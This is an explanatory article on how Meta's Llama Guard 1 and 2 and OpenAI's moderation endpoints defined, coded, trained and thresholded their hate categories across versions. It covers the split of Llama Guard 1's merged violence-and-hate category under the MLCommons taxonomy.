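# How Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation models redefined hate from version to version

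## What is a hate category in a safety classifier, and what can change in it?

A safety classifier is a model that classifies text, or in some versions images, as harmful or not, and labels the kind of harm. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Social platforms use them to check posts. Each classifier has a taxonomy, the full list of harm categories it can assign. Hate is a common category, and roughly covers attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability.

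Meta publishes Llama Guard, a well-known family of these classifiers whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI runs another family, its moderation models, on its own servers and lets developers call them for free. Both companies revised their taxonomies, including the hate category, between 2022 and 2026. If the number of messages classified as hateful changes in logs from those years, the cause may therefore be a change in what users wrote or a change in the classifier.

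### Two output formats

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned for classification. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes four parts of the first version's input: a numbered list of categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists category codes, such as O1 or S10. In a sample from NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, the model is given a question about how to make a bomb and outputs "unsafe" and then "S9", its code for indiscriminate weapons.

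Since the taxonomy is part of the prompt, whoever runs the model can delete a category, reorder the list or write a new one. Meta trained the model to handle such changes. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers between training examples so that the model would not memorise the format. In some examples they also removed every violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". This trains the model to label hateful text as safe if no category in the prompt covers it.

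Llama Guard also gives a score, the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word, but this score covers all the listed categories together. To get a score for hate alone, a user has to run the model with hate as the only category in the prompt. Inan and colleagues produced their results for single categories this way.

Developers cannot reword the categories in OpenAI's endpoint (the address to which their software sends content). According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, each answer contains an overall flag, plus a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Two of these, hate and hate/threatening, concern hate. The second is a subcategory for hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group. Both apply only to text, so an image sent without text should get a hate score of 0 whatever it depicts.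 Llama Guard 4 applies its hate category to both text and images.

A hosted model can also change without any action by the developer, which is why OpenAI distinguishes snapshots from aliases. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name, such as "latest", that can be pointed to a new snapshot. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page lists two aliases for the previous generation, text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable, which both pointed to the snapshot text-moderation-007. Software that calls the current alias, omni-moderation-latest, will switch models when OpenAI points that alias to a new snapshot.

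A provider can also withdraw a snapshot. OpenAI shut down text-moderation-007 and its two aliases on 27 October 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page. Developers can no longer call that model through the standard API, so comparing its hate scores with another model's generally requires results saved earlier. Llama Guard 1, by contrast, can still be run from a downloaded copy.

### The layers of a category

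A developer can change five things about a hate category: its name and code, its written definition, the list of protected characteristics in that definition, the labelled data used to train the model, and the threshold score at which the classifier counts content as a violation.

Take the post "Nobody from that caste should eat in this restaurant". Imagine a classifier that files hate under S9, defines it as content that promotes hate on the basis of race, religion or caste, gives this post a hate score of 0.6, and flags anything above 0.5. Its developer could make any one of these changes and leave the rest alone:

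- Renumber hate as S10. The classifier still flags the post, but anyone who counts S9 loses it.
- Narrow the definition to content that dehumanizes people, with the same list of characteristics. A reasonable labeller might now let the post pass, since it excludes people without calling them less than human.
- Delete caste from the list. The post is no longer hate on paper.
- Retrain on new labelled examples, after which the post scores 0.4 and escapes the flag. Not a word of the policy has changed.
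- Raise the threshold to 0.7. The model and the score are the same as before, and the flag disappears.

Editing the definition or the list changes what should count as hate, but a classifier with fixed categories keeps flagging the same posts until someone retrains it.

Meta's *Llama Guard 2* page lists hate as S9 and self-harm as S10. In Llama Guard 4, S9 is indiscriminate weapons and S10 is hate. A dashboard that still used the Llama Guard 2 codes to label Llama Guard 4's output would file the bomb question above under hate, and hate under self-harm.

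OpenAI avoided that break. When it released its current model in 2024, it announced on its developer forum, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that it had updated the endpoint "in a backwards compatible way", so existing software could keep reading the same hate fields. This compatibility can also make a change hard to spot afterwards. Each response includes a model field, but in OpenAI's sample that field holds the alias rather than the dated snapshot, so a future change of snapshot might not show up in a developer's log.

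Wording can also differ while the model stays the same. OpenAI's guide and its API reference, *Moderations*, describe the same current model but define its "illicit" category differently. The guide covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and the reference adds advice that helps with "the planning or execution of wrongdoing". Their definitions of hate match. Someone who came across the two versions a year apart could easily mistake the difference for a policy change. Meta's list of protected characteristics for Llama Guard 2 includes serious disease, but OpenAI's current list does not.

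Training data can have a very large effect. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the paper behind OpenAI's first endpoint, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that early versions of their model classed the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, they wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which produced hateful examples when the subject was a demographic group and harmless ones when it was an object such as a black blanket. With the taxonomy unchanged, adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples raised the model's average AUPRC for hate, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.417 to 0.551, and a further 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.843.

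New versions also tend to use a new base model. OpenAI built its current classifier on GPT-4o, and Meta cut Llama Guard 4 down from Llama 4 Scout, so a change in hate results between versions rarely has a single cause.

Thresholds are harder to observe because OpenAI's guide does not state them, but they are evidently not all 0.5. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user posted the scores for an image that the model had flagged for violence at 0.35. In the guide's own sample, a still from a war film scored 0.38 for violence/graphic and was not flagged in that category. If OpenAI used the same settings in both cases, each category has its own threshold, and the one for hate could be almost any value.

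Many developers will ignore the flag and apply their own cut-off to the score. In its launch post for the current model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI said that it had calibrated the scores to better represent the probability of a violation. A developer who blocked posts at a hate score of 0.7 under the old model and kept that rule may therefore have become stricter or more lenient. OpenAI warns in its guide that such rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

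### Why the written definition need not be what the model enforces

It is tempting to read the published definition as the rule that the classifier applies. Neither family works quite like that.

The category list Meta shows for Llama Guard 2 contains only names, so the hate entry is just "S9: Hate." Users can add the full description to the prompt. If they don't, the definition has no direct influence on the answer, which depends on what the model learned from labelled examples and what it had already learned about the word "hate". Users can also replace Meta's definition with their own.

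Inan and colleagues ran the first Llama Guard on a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy, using three versions of the category text in the prompt. The AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when two to four examples per category were added. These figures suggest that much of the model's behaviour comes from training and doesn't change when someone rewrites the category list. However, they cover harmful against harmless content overall, so the effect on hate specifically could differ.

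OpenAI's one-sentence public definition of hate contains little of the detail in the instructions for annotators, the people who label the training data. Markov and colleagues gave their annotators detailed definitions with many examples, and held regular sessions on ambiguous cases to make the instructions more precise. The taxonomy in their paper, for example, exempts hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. The hate definition in the current guide has no such exemption, so a developer who reads only the guide can't tell whether a news report that quotes a racist speech should count.

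In June 2026, OpenAI published an information sheet on the current model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It repeats the thirteen short definitions but does not include the annotators' instructions. It refers readers to the older paper and the launch post for details of annotation.

Even with perfect instructions, a model can still make errors by learning patterns that aren't in the written definition of hate. Markov and colleagues found that their model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, likely because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The model also gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

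### The releases

The table lists the main versions. OpenAI has no separate codes, so the field name does both jobs.

| Release | Date | Categories | Name and code for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first moderation endpoint | 2022 | 7 | hate; hate/threatening |
| OpenAI's later text-moderation snapshots, up to 007 | In use by December 2023; shut down 27 October 2025 | 11 | hate; hate/threatening |
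| Llama Guard 1 | December 2023 | 6 | Violence & Hate, O1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Between December 2023 and July 2024 | 11 | Hate, S9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B; also 1B and vision variants) | July 2024 (8B) | 14 (8B) | Hate, S10 |
| omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | 26 September 2024 | 13 | hate; hate/threatening |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29 April 2025 | 14 | Hate, S10 |

Some dates in the table are more certain than others. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts the model, and NVIDIA give the same day for Llama Guard 4. Meta's page on Llama Guard 2 has no date, so the table only places that version between the ones before and after it. The July 2024 date for Llama Guard 3 comes from a software directory, There's AI For That's *Llama Guard 3*, and deserves some caution. The directory describes the output as structured data with a rationale, whereas the model card on Microsoft's site, Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*,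 describes the usual verdict and list of categories. According to the card, Meta aligned this version with the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

The model of Markov and colleagues predicted eight categories, but OpenAI's first public endpoint had only seven because OpenAI was still working on harassment. By December 2023, Inan and colleagues counted eleven, including harassment, harassment/threatening and two more self-harm subcategories. The 2024 model added illicit and illicit/violent.

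OpenAI had not replaced that model by late November 2026. Its *Changelog* lists one later addition to the moderation endpoint, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which OpenAI released to approved organisations on 16 November 2026 and which returns no hate score. In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety reasoning models, as a separate line. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which includes notices up to 10 November 2026, does not include the current moderation model. Llama Guard 4 still appears to be Meta's newest version. A developer who adopts either family at the end of 2026 therefore gets a classifier from September 2024 (OpenAI) or April 2025 (Meta).

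## What did Llama Guard 1's "Violence and Hate" category cover?

Llama Guard 1, which Meta released in December 2023, combined hate and violence in a single category, O1. The category covered violence of every kind, including violence unrelated to hate.

Inan and colleagues define the category in two sentences. The first covers "statements that encourage or could help people plan or engage in violence", whoever the victim is. Advice on how to beat up a neighbour over a parking space counts, as does advice on how to attack a synagogue. The second adds statements that "advocate discrimination, contain slurs, or voice hateful sentiments" against people based on sensitive personal characteristics, even if they don't involve violence. A post that says a certain caste should not eat in a restaurant would qualify if caste is a sensitive characteristic.

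Llama Guard 1's definition of "Violence and Hate" doesn't settle which characteristics it covers. It names eight (race, color, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity and disability) but introduces them with "ex:", so they are only examples. Caste, age and serious disease could also qualify. In practice, the decision fell to whoever labelled the training data, and then to the model.

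Some hostile content fits neither sentence of the definition. "You're a worthless idiot" attacks one person without mentioning a sensitive personal characteristic, and Inan and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy has no specific guidance for harassment. Approval of past violence is harder to place. The definitions for weapons, self-harm and criminal planning all include content that condones the act, but the definition for violence and hate mentions only encouragement and help. A strict labeller might have labelled "he deserved that beating" as Criminal Planning or as safe.

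### The text in the prompt

The category text in the model's prompt is longer. Meta gives it on the prompt-format page for Llama Guard 1, where each category lists what the speaker should not do and what the speaker can do.

| | Definition in the paper | O1 text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Statements that encourage it or could help people plan or engage in it | Helping people plan or engage in it; encouraging it |
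| Discrimination | Advocating it | Encouraging it |
| Sentiments | "hateful" | "hateful, derogatory, or demeaning" |
| Slurs and insults | Statements that "contain slurs" | Using slurs; creating insults based on the characteristics |
| Characteristics | Eight, after "ex:" | The same eight, after "like" |
| Permitted content | None listed | Information on violence and discrimination; discussion of hate, violence and violent historical events |

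The word "demeaning" makes O1's wording broader. "Women are too emotional to be judges" is plainly demeaning, but people could disagree about whether it is hateful. The prompt text may be narrower on slurs, because a newspaper that quotes a slur publishes a statement that contains one without necessarily using it. The list of permitted content doesn't resolve this, because it allows discussion of hate but doesn't mention quotation, which OpenAI's 2023 paper explicitly exempts.

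It isn't clear that the extra words affected the labels. According to Inan and colleagues, the annotators worked from the taxonomy in the paper, while the training prompts contained guidelines in the "should not" and "can" format. If so, the annotators and the model were given different wordings, and the annotators may never have marked a statement as a violation merely because it was demeaning.

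O1 also reads like rules for a chatbot, though Meta uses the same text to judge users' messages. Strictly speaking, someone who asks how to stab a person isn't helping anybody plan violence, but the model presumably learned to flag such requests from labelled examples. Violent words alone shouldn't trigger a flag. In the sample on Meta's model card, the model classifies an exchange about how to kill a Linux process as safe.

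### The tie-break with Criminal Planning

Most violence is also a crime, so a plan for a murder could belong under O1 (Violence & Hate) or O3 (Criminal Planning). Inan and colleagues count an item as Criminal Planning only if it could not be read as violating any other harm type. For example, they place statements that encourage violence under Violence & Hate.

The rule put plans for murder, assault and terrorism under Violence and Hate (O1), even if they had no hateful element, and put other criminal plans under Criminal Planning. Inan and colleagues give arson, kidnapping and theft as examples of these other plans. Kidnapping is an odd choice because it usually involves force, so a labeller could easily read it as violence.

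The number of O1 flags in a log is therefore not a measure of hate. It would rise if more users asked how to hurt an ex-husband, just as it would if more users posted racist abuse.

The rule also did not resolve some overlaps. A request for instructions to build a bomb for use at a mosque fits both O1 and the category for guns and illegal weapons, and the taxonomy has no stated order of priority between them. The model can output several codes for one message, but each prompt in the training data seems to have had a single category, because the published counts for the six harm categories and the safe class add up to exactly 13,997, the number of prompts in the dataset.

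The O3 text on Meta's prompt-format page does not include the tie-break rule, so a model prompted with that text could only have learned the rule from how annotators applied it.

### How Meta made the labelled data

Meta started from data that Anthropic had collected by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States talked with a chatbot and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic released 38,961 of these attacks.

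Inan and colleagues took only the first user message from conversations in this data. They had an internal version of Llama write new responses, some cooperating with the request and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. After cleaning, the dataset held 13,997 prompt-response pairs, which the researchers split at random, using three quarters for training and the rest for testing.

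Violence & Hate accounted for 1,750 prompts and 1,909 responses, about 26% of the unsafe items of each type. Only Criminal Planning was larger, with 3,915 prompts and 4,292 responses. Self-harm had 89 prompts and 96 responses. Inan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,750 prompts involved hate and how many involved only violence.

Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks from the Anthropic data with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common tags included discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, and violence and incitement. Both halves of O1 were therefore probably well represented in Meta's data. The evidence doesn't support a more precise conclusion, because the sample was only about 3% of the attacks and Meta assigned its own labels.

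The origin of the prompts also affects what kind of hate the model was trained on. Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to be creative and to avoid obvious profanity, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y. Much of the hateful material in Meta's prompts is therefore probably requests for insults, written by a small group of Americans, rather than abuse that people post at each other on social platforms. Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was also entirely in English, and Inan and colleagues don't guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

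Meta describes the data slightly differently in the paper and on the model card. The paper mentions only Anthropic's prompts, and using three quarters of the 13,997 examples for training would mean about 10,500. On the model card, Meta describes a mix of Anthropic's prompts and red-teaming examples collected in house, with about 13,000 training examples. Meta may have counted loosely on the card, or the released model may have had extra training data. The category counts above come from the paper, so they might not match the released model's data exactly.

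### Results on Meta's own test set

On the held-out quarter of the data, Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.857 for prompts and 0.835 for responses in the merged category. The prompt score is middling for the model, whose single-category scores on prompts ranged from 0.692 for sexual content to 0.944 for controlled substances.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 0.666 and 0.725 on the same category, but the comparison is uneven. The test favored Llama Guard because it used the definitions Llama Guard was trained on. However, the researchers scored the endpoint on an easier set of items by removing content from the other harm categories, which Llama Guard had to tell apart from violence and hate.

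The appendix also gives results at a single threshold of 0.5, which are easier to interpret than an AUPRC:

| Merged category, threshold 0.5 | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged items that belonged in the category (precision) | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Share of the category's items that the model caught (recall) | 86.8% | 76.1% |

According to Meta's annotators, a third of the prompts that Llama Guard flagged for violence and hate did not belong in that category. Many of these were probably harmful in some other way. When the researchers ignored the category and asked only whether a flagged prompt was unsafe, precision rose to 88%. A kidnapping request that annotators had filed under Criminal Planning, for example, would count as correct only under this second measure.

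None of these figures measures hate alone. Suppose that 60 of every 100 prompts in the merged category were about violence and 40 were about hate. A model that caught all 60 violent prompts but only 27 of the 40 hateful ones would have a recall of 87%, almost exactly the published figure, while missing about a third of the hate. A model that caught all the hate and missed 13 of the violent prompts would have the same recall. Meta would have had to label violence and hate separately to measure recall on each.

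Inan and colleagues explain the model's weaker results for individual categories on OpenAI's test set by saying that it "does not distinguish between the categories Hate, Hate (Calling for Violence), and Violence". OpenAI's endpoint calls the middle category hate/threatening. A developer who switched from that endpoint to Llama Guard 1 would have found all three under one code, O1. The developer could delete the lines about violence from the O1 text and keep those about hate, but the model had never learned to separate the two from Meta's labels.

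### Why did Meta merge hate and violence?

Meta doesn't seem to have given a reason for drawing the category this way, so any explanation is an inference. Inan and colleagues call their list of categories a "sample taxonomy", say that no single standard existed, and say they based it on commonly considered risks. On the model card, Meta cites the taxonomies of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as inspiration and adds that its own doesn't necessarily reflect its internal policies. Meta's launch post, *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), presents the model as something for developers to customise and doesn't discuss individual categories. These statements explain why Meta may not have worried much about where to draw the lines.

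Inan and colleagues note that OpenAI's endpoint and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety both list hate and violence separately. Meta therefore can't have copied the combined category from these classifiers, though it could have copied it from something else from one of the companies it cites.

Usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model, are a better candidate for a precedent. OpenAI's policy at the time had a single item for "hateful, harassing, or violent content", according to a comparison in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). That paper came out two months before Llama Guard and used a combined category, "Hate/Harass/Violence", to test models. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which dates from March 2023 according to 9to5Google's *Google publishes its Generative AI ‘prohibited use policy’ and other terms* (2023), is a weaker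 precedent because it treats hatred as one kind of content that may harm individuals or groups but lists violent extremism alongside crime.

Some of the category names probably came from inside Meta. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on the model family Meta used to build Llama Guard, mentions "criminal planning" and "regulated or controlled substances" among the risks that Meta's red teamers probed. Both names reappear in Llama Guard's taxonomy. The paper's examples don't include "violence and hate," so they don't explain why Meta merged the two.

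A shortage of data doesn't convincingly explain why Meta combined violence and hate. Meta kept self-harm as its own category with only 89 prompts, and the 1,750 prompts in "Violence and Hate" would have been enough for two categories of reasonable size unless almost all were of one kind.

Overlap between the two subjects is a more plausible reason for the merger. A call to burn down a mosque is both hateful and violent, and if annotators could assign only one category, separate categories would have forced them to choose. OpenAI handled this overlap with a subcategory, hate/threatening. Merging the two is simpler, and the tie-break with Criminal Planning shows that Meta was thinking about such overlaps. But Meta didn't need to merge them, because it could have added another tie-break for hateful calls for violence.

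There was also a case for grouping violence with crime and leaving hate by itself. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests, has a separate domain for hate speech because the law on it varies. The First Amendment often protects hate speech in the United States, while in Germany it can be a criminal offence. Helping with a murder is illegal in both. On this reasoning, Llama Guard 1 was right to keep hate out of Criminal Planning, but its tie-break should have assigned violence to that category.

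Other developers could separate hate from violence again without rewriting the hate policy. NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, a classifier built on Llama Guard, has a "Hate/Identity Hate" category that opens with O1's line about hateful, derogatory or demeaning sentiments.

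## How did Llama Guard 2 separate hate from violence?

Llama Guard 2 puts hate in category S9 and violent crimes in S1. Meta adopted this division from a list of hazards that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had drawn up for testing chatbot safety.

### The list Meta adopted

MLCommons became known for MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computer systems run AI models. It founded a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023, with initial funding from Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. On 15 April 2024, MLCommons announced the group's first benchmark, v0.5, as a proof of concept.

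The benchmark puts 43,090 prompts to a chatbot and measures the share of unsafe responses for each kind of hazard, so the group needed an agreed list of hazards. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, explain that existing taxonomies had gaps and didn't fit the benchmark's scope, so the group wrote a new one with 13 categories, seven of which have tests in v0.5. A few of the paper's authors did most of this work over ten weeks. The group also interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies.

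A merged category for violence and hate would have suited the benchmark badly, because the group wanted categories that didn't overlap. It designed each prompt to fit exactly one category so that no failure would count twice. When Vidgen and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 17 others, they had to list Llama Guard 1's "Violence and Hate" under three of their own hazards: hate, violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. They say that broad categories such as "Illegal activities" make results hard to interpret, and the criticism applies equally well to "Violence and Hate".

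The MLCommons hate hazard covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". The paper's glossary defines demeaning people as ridiculing, insulting or condemning them because of such a characteristic. It defines dehumanizing them as indicating, even if only by implication, that they are subhuman or comparable to animals.

MLCommons only partly separated hate from violence. Its hate hazard has four subcategories: demeaning remarks, emotional harm, exclusion, and physical harm, which includes murder and genocide. Vidgen and colleagues concede that some of their prompts, such as violent hate speech, could fit two categories. The overlap matters for the benchmark because 27,250 of its prompts test for hate, far more than for any other hazard. The number is high because MLCommons inserted the names of different protected groups into its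 templates.

Meta released Llama Guard 2 alongside Llama 3, whose licence gives a release date of 18 April 2024. MLCommons had announced the benchmark three days before, so Meta must have seen the taxonomy earlier. This is unsurprising because at least eight of the paper's roughly one hundred authors worked at Meta, including Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, who had also co-written the Llama Guard 1 paper.

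### Where the parts of the old category went

The table follows the definitions in Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2. "Not named" means that no definition mentions the content, though a labeller might still assign it to a category.

| Content | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or helping with murder, assault or terrorism | O1, Violence & Hate | S1, Violent Crimes |
| The same crimes with a hateful motive | O1 | S1, as "hate-motivated violent crimes" |
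| Helping with a kidnapping | O3, Criminal Planning | S1 |
| Threats and intimidation | Not named | S2, Non-Violent Crimes |
| Encouraging hate-motivated crimes without violence | Not named; O1 or O3 | S2 |
| Demeaning remarks about a protected group | O1 | S9, Hate |
| Slurs | O1 | Not named; S9 if they demean people |
| Advocating discrimination | O1 | Not named; S9 if the wording demeans people |

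Advocacy of discrimination has the least certain place in the new taxonomy. Llama Guard 1's definition of O1 explicitly included it, while Meta's definition of S9 covers only demeaning and dehumanizing people. A polite argument that landlords should be free to turn away Muslims violates O1. Whether it violates S9 depends on whether a labeller thinks that excluding people demeans them. MLCommons annotators would have had good reason to decide that it does, because MLCommons lists social, political and economic exclusion as subcategories of hate, but Meta left those subcategories off the model card.

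Llama Guard 2 also limited its violence category to crimes. O1 covered violence whether or not it was legal. S1 covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the commission of violent crimes", and Meta specifies "unlawful violence". Someone who writes that the state should hang burglars is encouraging violence, but a court-ordered execution under a valid law isn't a crime. A strict labeller could have filed the sentence under O1 but would struggle to file it under S1.

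Meta doesn't specify whose law applies. Vidgen and colleagues say they relied on international norms rather than the laws of particular countries, and that legality alone did not determine their categories. On that reading, a call for genocide would violate S1 even if a country's government supported it.

The added verb "endorse" may or may not cover "he deserved that beating", which had no clear place in Llama Guard 1. In ordinary English, the sentence endorses an assault. Under the MLCommons glossary's unusual definition, a response endorses an action if it provides material information to someone who has indicated that they intend to carry it out. Praise for a past beating wouldn't meet that definition. Meta uses the word without defining it, so it isn't clear which meaning its labellers applied.

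A hateful threat can now fall under up to three categories. For example, a message to a Muslim family might read "Get out of this street, you rats, or we'll burn you out". It is a threat, which Meta lists under S2 even though the threatened act is violent. It arguably endorses a hate-motivated violent crime, which belongs under S1. It also compares people to animals because of their religion, which is a clear case of dehumanizing speech under S9.

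Llama Guard 2 can output several codes for one message, so it could in principle return all three. Meta gives no order of priority on the card and doesn't say whether its labellers could assign more than one category. MLCommons puts encouragement of non-physical harm under non-violent crimes, even when the motive is hatred, but it has no such rule for encouragement of physical harm with the same motive.

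Counting S9 flags in a Llama Guard 2 log may therefore understate hate, because some of the most serious hateful messages may appear only under S1 or S2. Llama Guard 1 had the opposite problem, since its O1 flags overstated hate. Adding S1 and S2 to the Llama Guard 2 count would include ordinary assaults and a great deal of fraud.

It is also hard to tell how well the model learned to separate hate from violence. Meta reports a false negative rate for hate, but it counted a hateful response as caught whenever the model output "unsafe", even with the wrong category. A model that labelled every hateful response as a violent crime would therefore have had a false negative rate of zero.

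### Two definitions of S9

Meta published two definitions of the hate category in Llama Guard 2. One is on the model card, and the other is on Meta's prompt-format page, in a longer description that developers can add to the prompt.

| | Model card | Prompt-format page |
|---|---|---|
| What the content does | "demean or dehumanize people" | "hateful toward people" |
| Stereotypes | Not mentioned | Content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" |
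| Term for the characteristics | "sensitive, personal characteristics" | "protected characteristics" |
| The list | Eleven characteristics, after "i.e." | The same eleven, in brackets |
| Form | A description of responses | A rule about what AI models should not create |

The first row matters mostly for mild content. A joke that mocks deaf people for mishearing things demeans them under the MLCommons definition because it ridicules them for a disability, but many people would call it unkind without calling it hateful. Defining hate as "hateful" content is also nearly circular, and it leaves more to the judgement of the labeller or the model.

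The sentence about stereotypes makes a bigger difference because it doesn't mention protected characteristics. Age isn't on either definition's list of those characteristics, so "Old people can't learn to use computers" wouldn't violate the first definition, but it would violate the second because it perpetuates a negative stereotype. Read literally, the second definition also covers the claim that accountants are boring. Meta presumably didn't intend that, and a sensible labeller would ignore the literal reading, but a language model with the definition in its prompt might apply it.

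Neither version mentions slurs or discrimination, which were both in Llama Guard 1's definition. Whether Meta narrowed its idea of hate in other ways depends on the page. Compared with O1, the model card drops "hateful" sentiments and keeps demeaning ones, while the prompt-format page drops demeaning sentiments, keeps hateful ones and adds stereotypes.

The model card's definition is more likely to be the one used to label the training data, because Meta says there that it obtained labels "on the Harm Taxonomy described above". The default prompt contains only the category names, so it includes neither definition. A developer who adds the longer description is giving the model wording that differs from the definition probably used for its labels. That could change how the model classifies stereotypes in particular, though Meta doesn't report a comparison of the two definitions.

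The two pages also differ on the other categories that took over parts of O1. On the prompt-format page, S2 has no entry for threats, intimidation or hate-motivated crimes, and S1 lists "hate crimes" without saying that they must be violent. A hateful act of vandalism falls under S2 on the model card, but on the prompt-format page it could fall under S1 as a hate crime or S2 as vandalism. The message about burning out a family no longer has an entry that clearly fits it. The prompt-format page also uses "excuses" where the model card uses "endorse". "Endorse" fits "he deserved that beating" better, so a developer who wants to catch praise for past violence would do better with the model card's longer description.

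Two researchers can therefore both report using Llama Guard 2 with Meta's definition of hate and mean different things. They would have to publish the whole prompt to make their results reproducible.

### A closed list of characteristics

For Llama Guard 1, Meta listed eight characteristics after "ex:", as examples. The Llama Guard 2 model card lists eleven after "i.e.", which means the list is complete.

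| Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|
| Race | Race |
| Color | Color |
| Not listed | Ethnicity |
| National origin | National origin |
| Religion | Religious affiliation |
| Disability | Disability |
| Not listed | Caste |
| Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
| Gender | Sex |
| Gender identity | Gender identity |
| Not listed | Serious disease |

The three additions remove doubt for someone applying the text strictly. Abuse of Dalits or of people with HIV clearly counts under S9, though it could already have counted under O1, whose list was open. Closing the list narrowed the definition, because age, pregnancy and immigration status could all have qualified under Llama Guard 1 but do not under S9.

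The change from "gender" to "sex" probably matters little in practice. Either word covers abuse of women, and "gender identity" covers abuse of transgender people in both versions. "Religious affiliation" is slightly narrower than "religion" if it means membership of a faith, which might leave out attacks on atheists. A trained labeller would probably never notice either difference.

The list on the model card matches the MLCommons glossary exactly, down to the order and the "and/or" before the last item. But the main definition of hate in the same MLCommons paper points to a different list. Vidgen and colleagues say they took their approach from discrimination law in the United States, California and Western Europe, and their examples of protected groups include the elderly and pregnant people, whom the glossary leaves out. An insult aimed at pensioners is therefore hate under the main definition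 but not under the glossary's version, which Meta adopted.

The glossary's list probably came from Meta. In early 2024 the hate speech rules for Facebook and Instagram protected people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. The S9 list has the same items in the same order, with "color" added after "race". The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly for an item as unusual as serious disease. The simplest explanation is that someone from Meta brought the company's list to the working group, and Meta then readopted it as part of an industry taxonomy. This is an inference, since neither organization gives this account.

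Meta did not adopt everything MLCommons had written about protected groups. Vidgen and colleagues exclude attacks based on profession, political affiliation or criminal record, such as abuse of police officers, Republicans or convicted terrorists. S9 does not state this exclusion, but its closed list of protected characteristics has the same effect. Vidgen and colleagues also include people whom others mistakenly believe to have a protected characteristic, so a Sikh man insulted by someone who thinks he is Muslim is a victim of hate. S9 has no equivalent sentence, although most labellers would surely reach the same result.

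### New labels for old data

Meta started with Llama Guard 1's training set and obtained new labels for it under the new taxonomy. Because O1 had merged hate and violence, each example had to be reviewed again, not just converted from the old code to a new one. Meta doesn't say whether people or a model did this work.

In the new data, a request for help with a stabbing should have the label S1, and a request for insults about Jews should have S9. The prompts are the same as before, so the limits of the original collection remain. Meta also mentions additional safety data from the development of Llama 3. It held some of this back for testing, which suggests it used the rest for training.

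A second change made the model more sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Meta prompted Llama 2 70B, an earlier and larger model, to write alternative policies that would reverse the labels of existing examples. It then trained Llama Guard 2 on the resulting examples, which it calls hard samples.

Suppose the training data contains a joke that demeans people of a certain caste, with the label "unsafe". Llama 2 70B might write a policy that prohibits demeaning remarks about race and religion but permits them about caste, which changes the correct label to "safe". A classifier that has only learned to associate such jokes with "unsafe" gets this example wrong, and can only get it right by using the policy. Similarly, a harmless question about a football match becomes unsafe if the policy prohibits any discussion of sport.

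Meta trained Llama Guard 1 with categories deleted from some prompts, which taught the model to detect whether a category was present. Rewriting the policy can teach a model the finer skill of detecting what the category covers. That also makes the difference between the two S9 definitions more important, since a model that is sensitive to the wording of its instructions is more likely to respond to a sentence about stereotypes. How much more likely is unknown. Meta doesn't publish the altered policies, say how many there were, or report whether anyone checked that they reversed the labels.

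### Did the change create a common standard?

Meta argues that classifiers are difficult to compare because each developer trains its classifier on its own policy, and each should do best on test data labelled under a similar policy. It concludes that the industry needs standards, and hopes that its use of the MLCommons taxonomy will encourage others to adopt it. This explains why Meta replaced its whole list. The new list separates hate from violence, but Meta doesn't argue for that change specifically.

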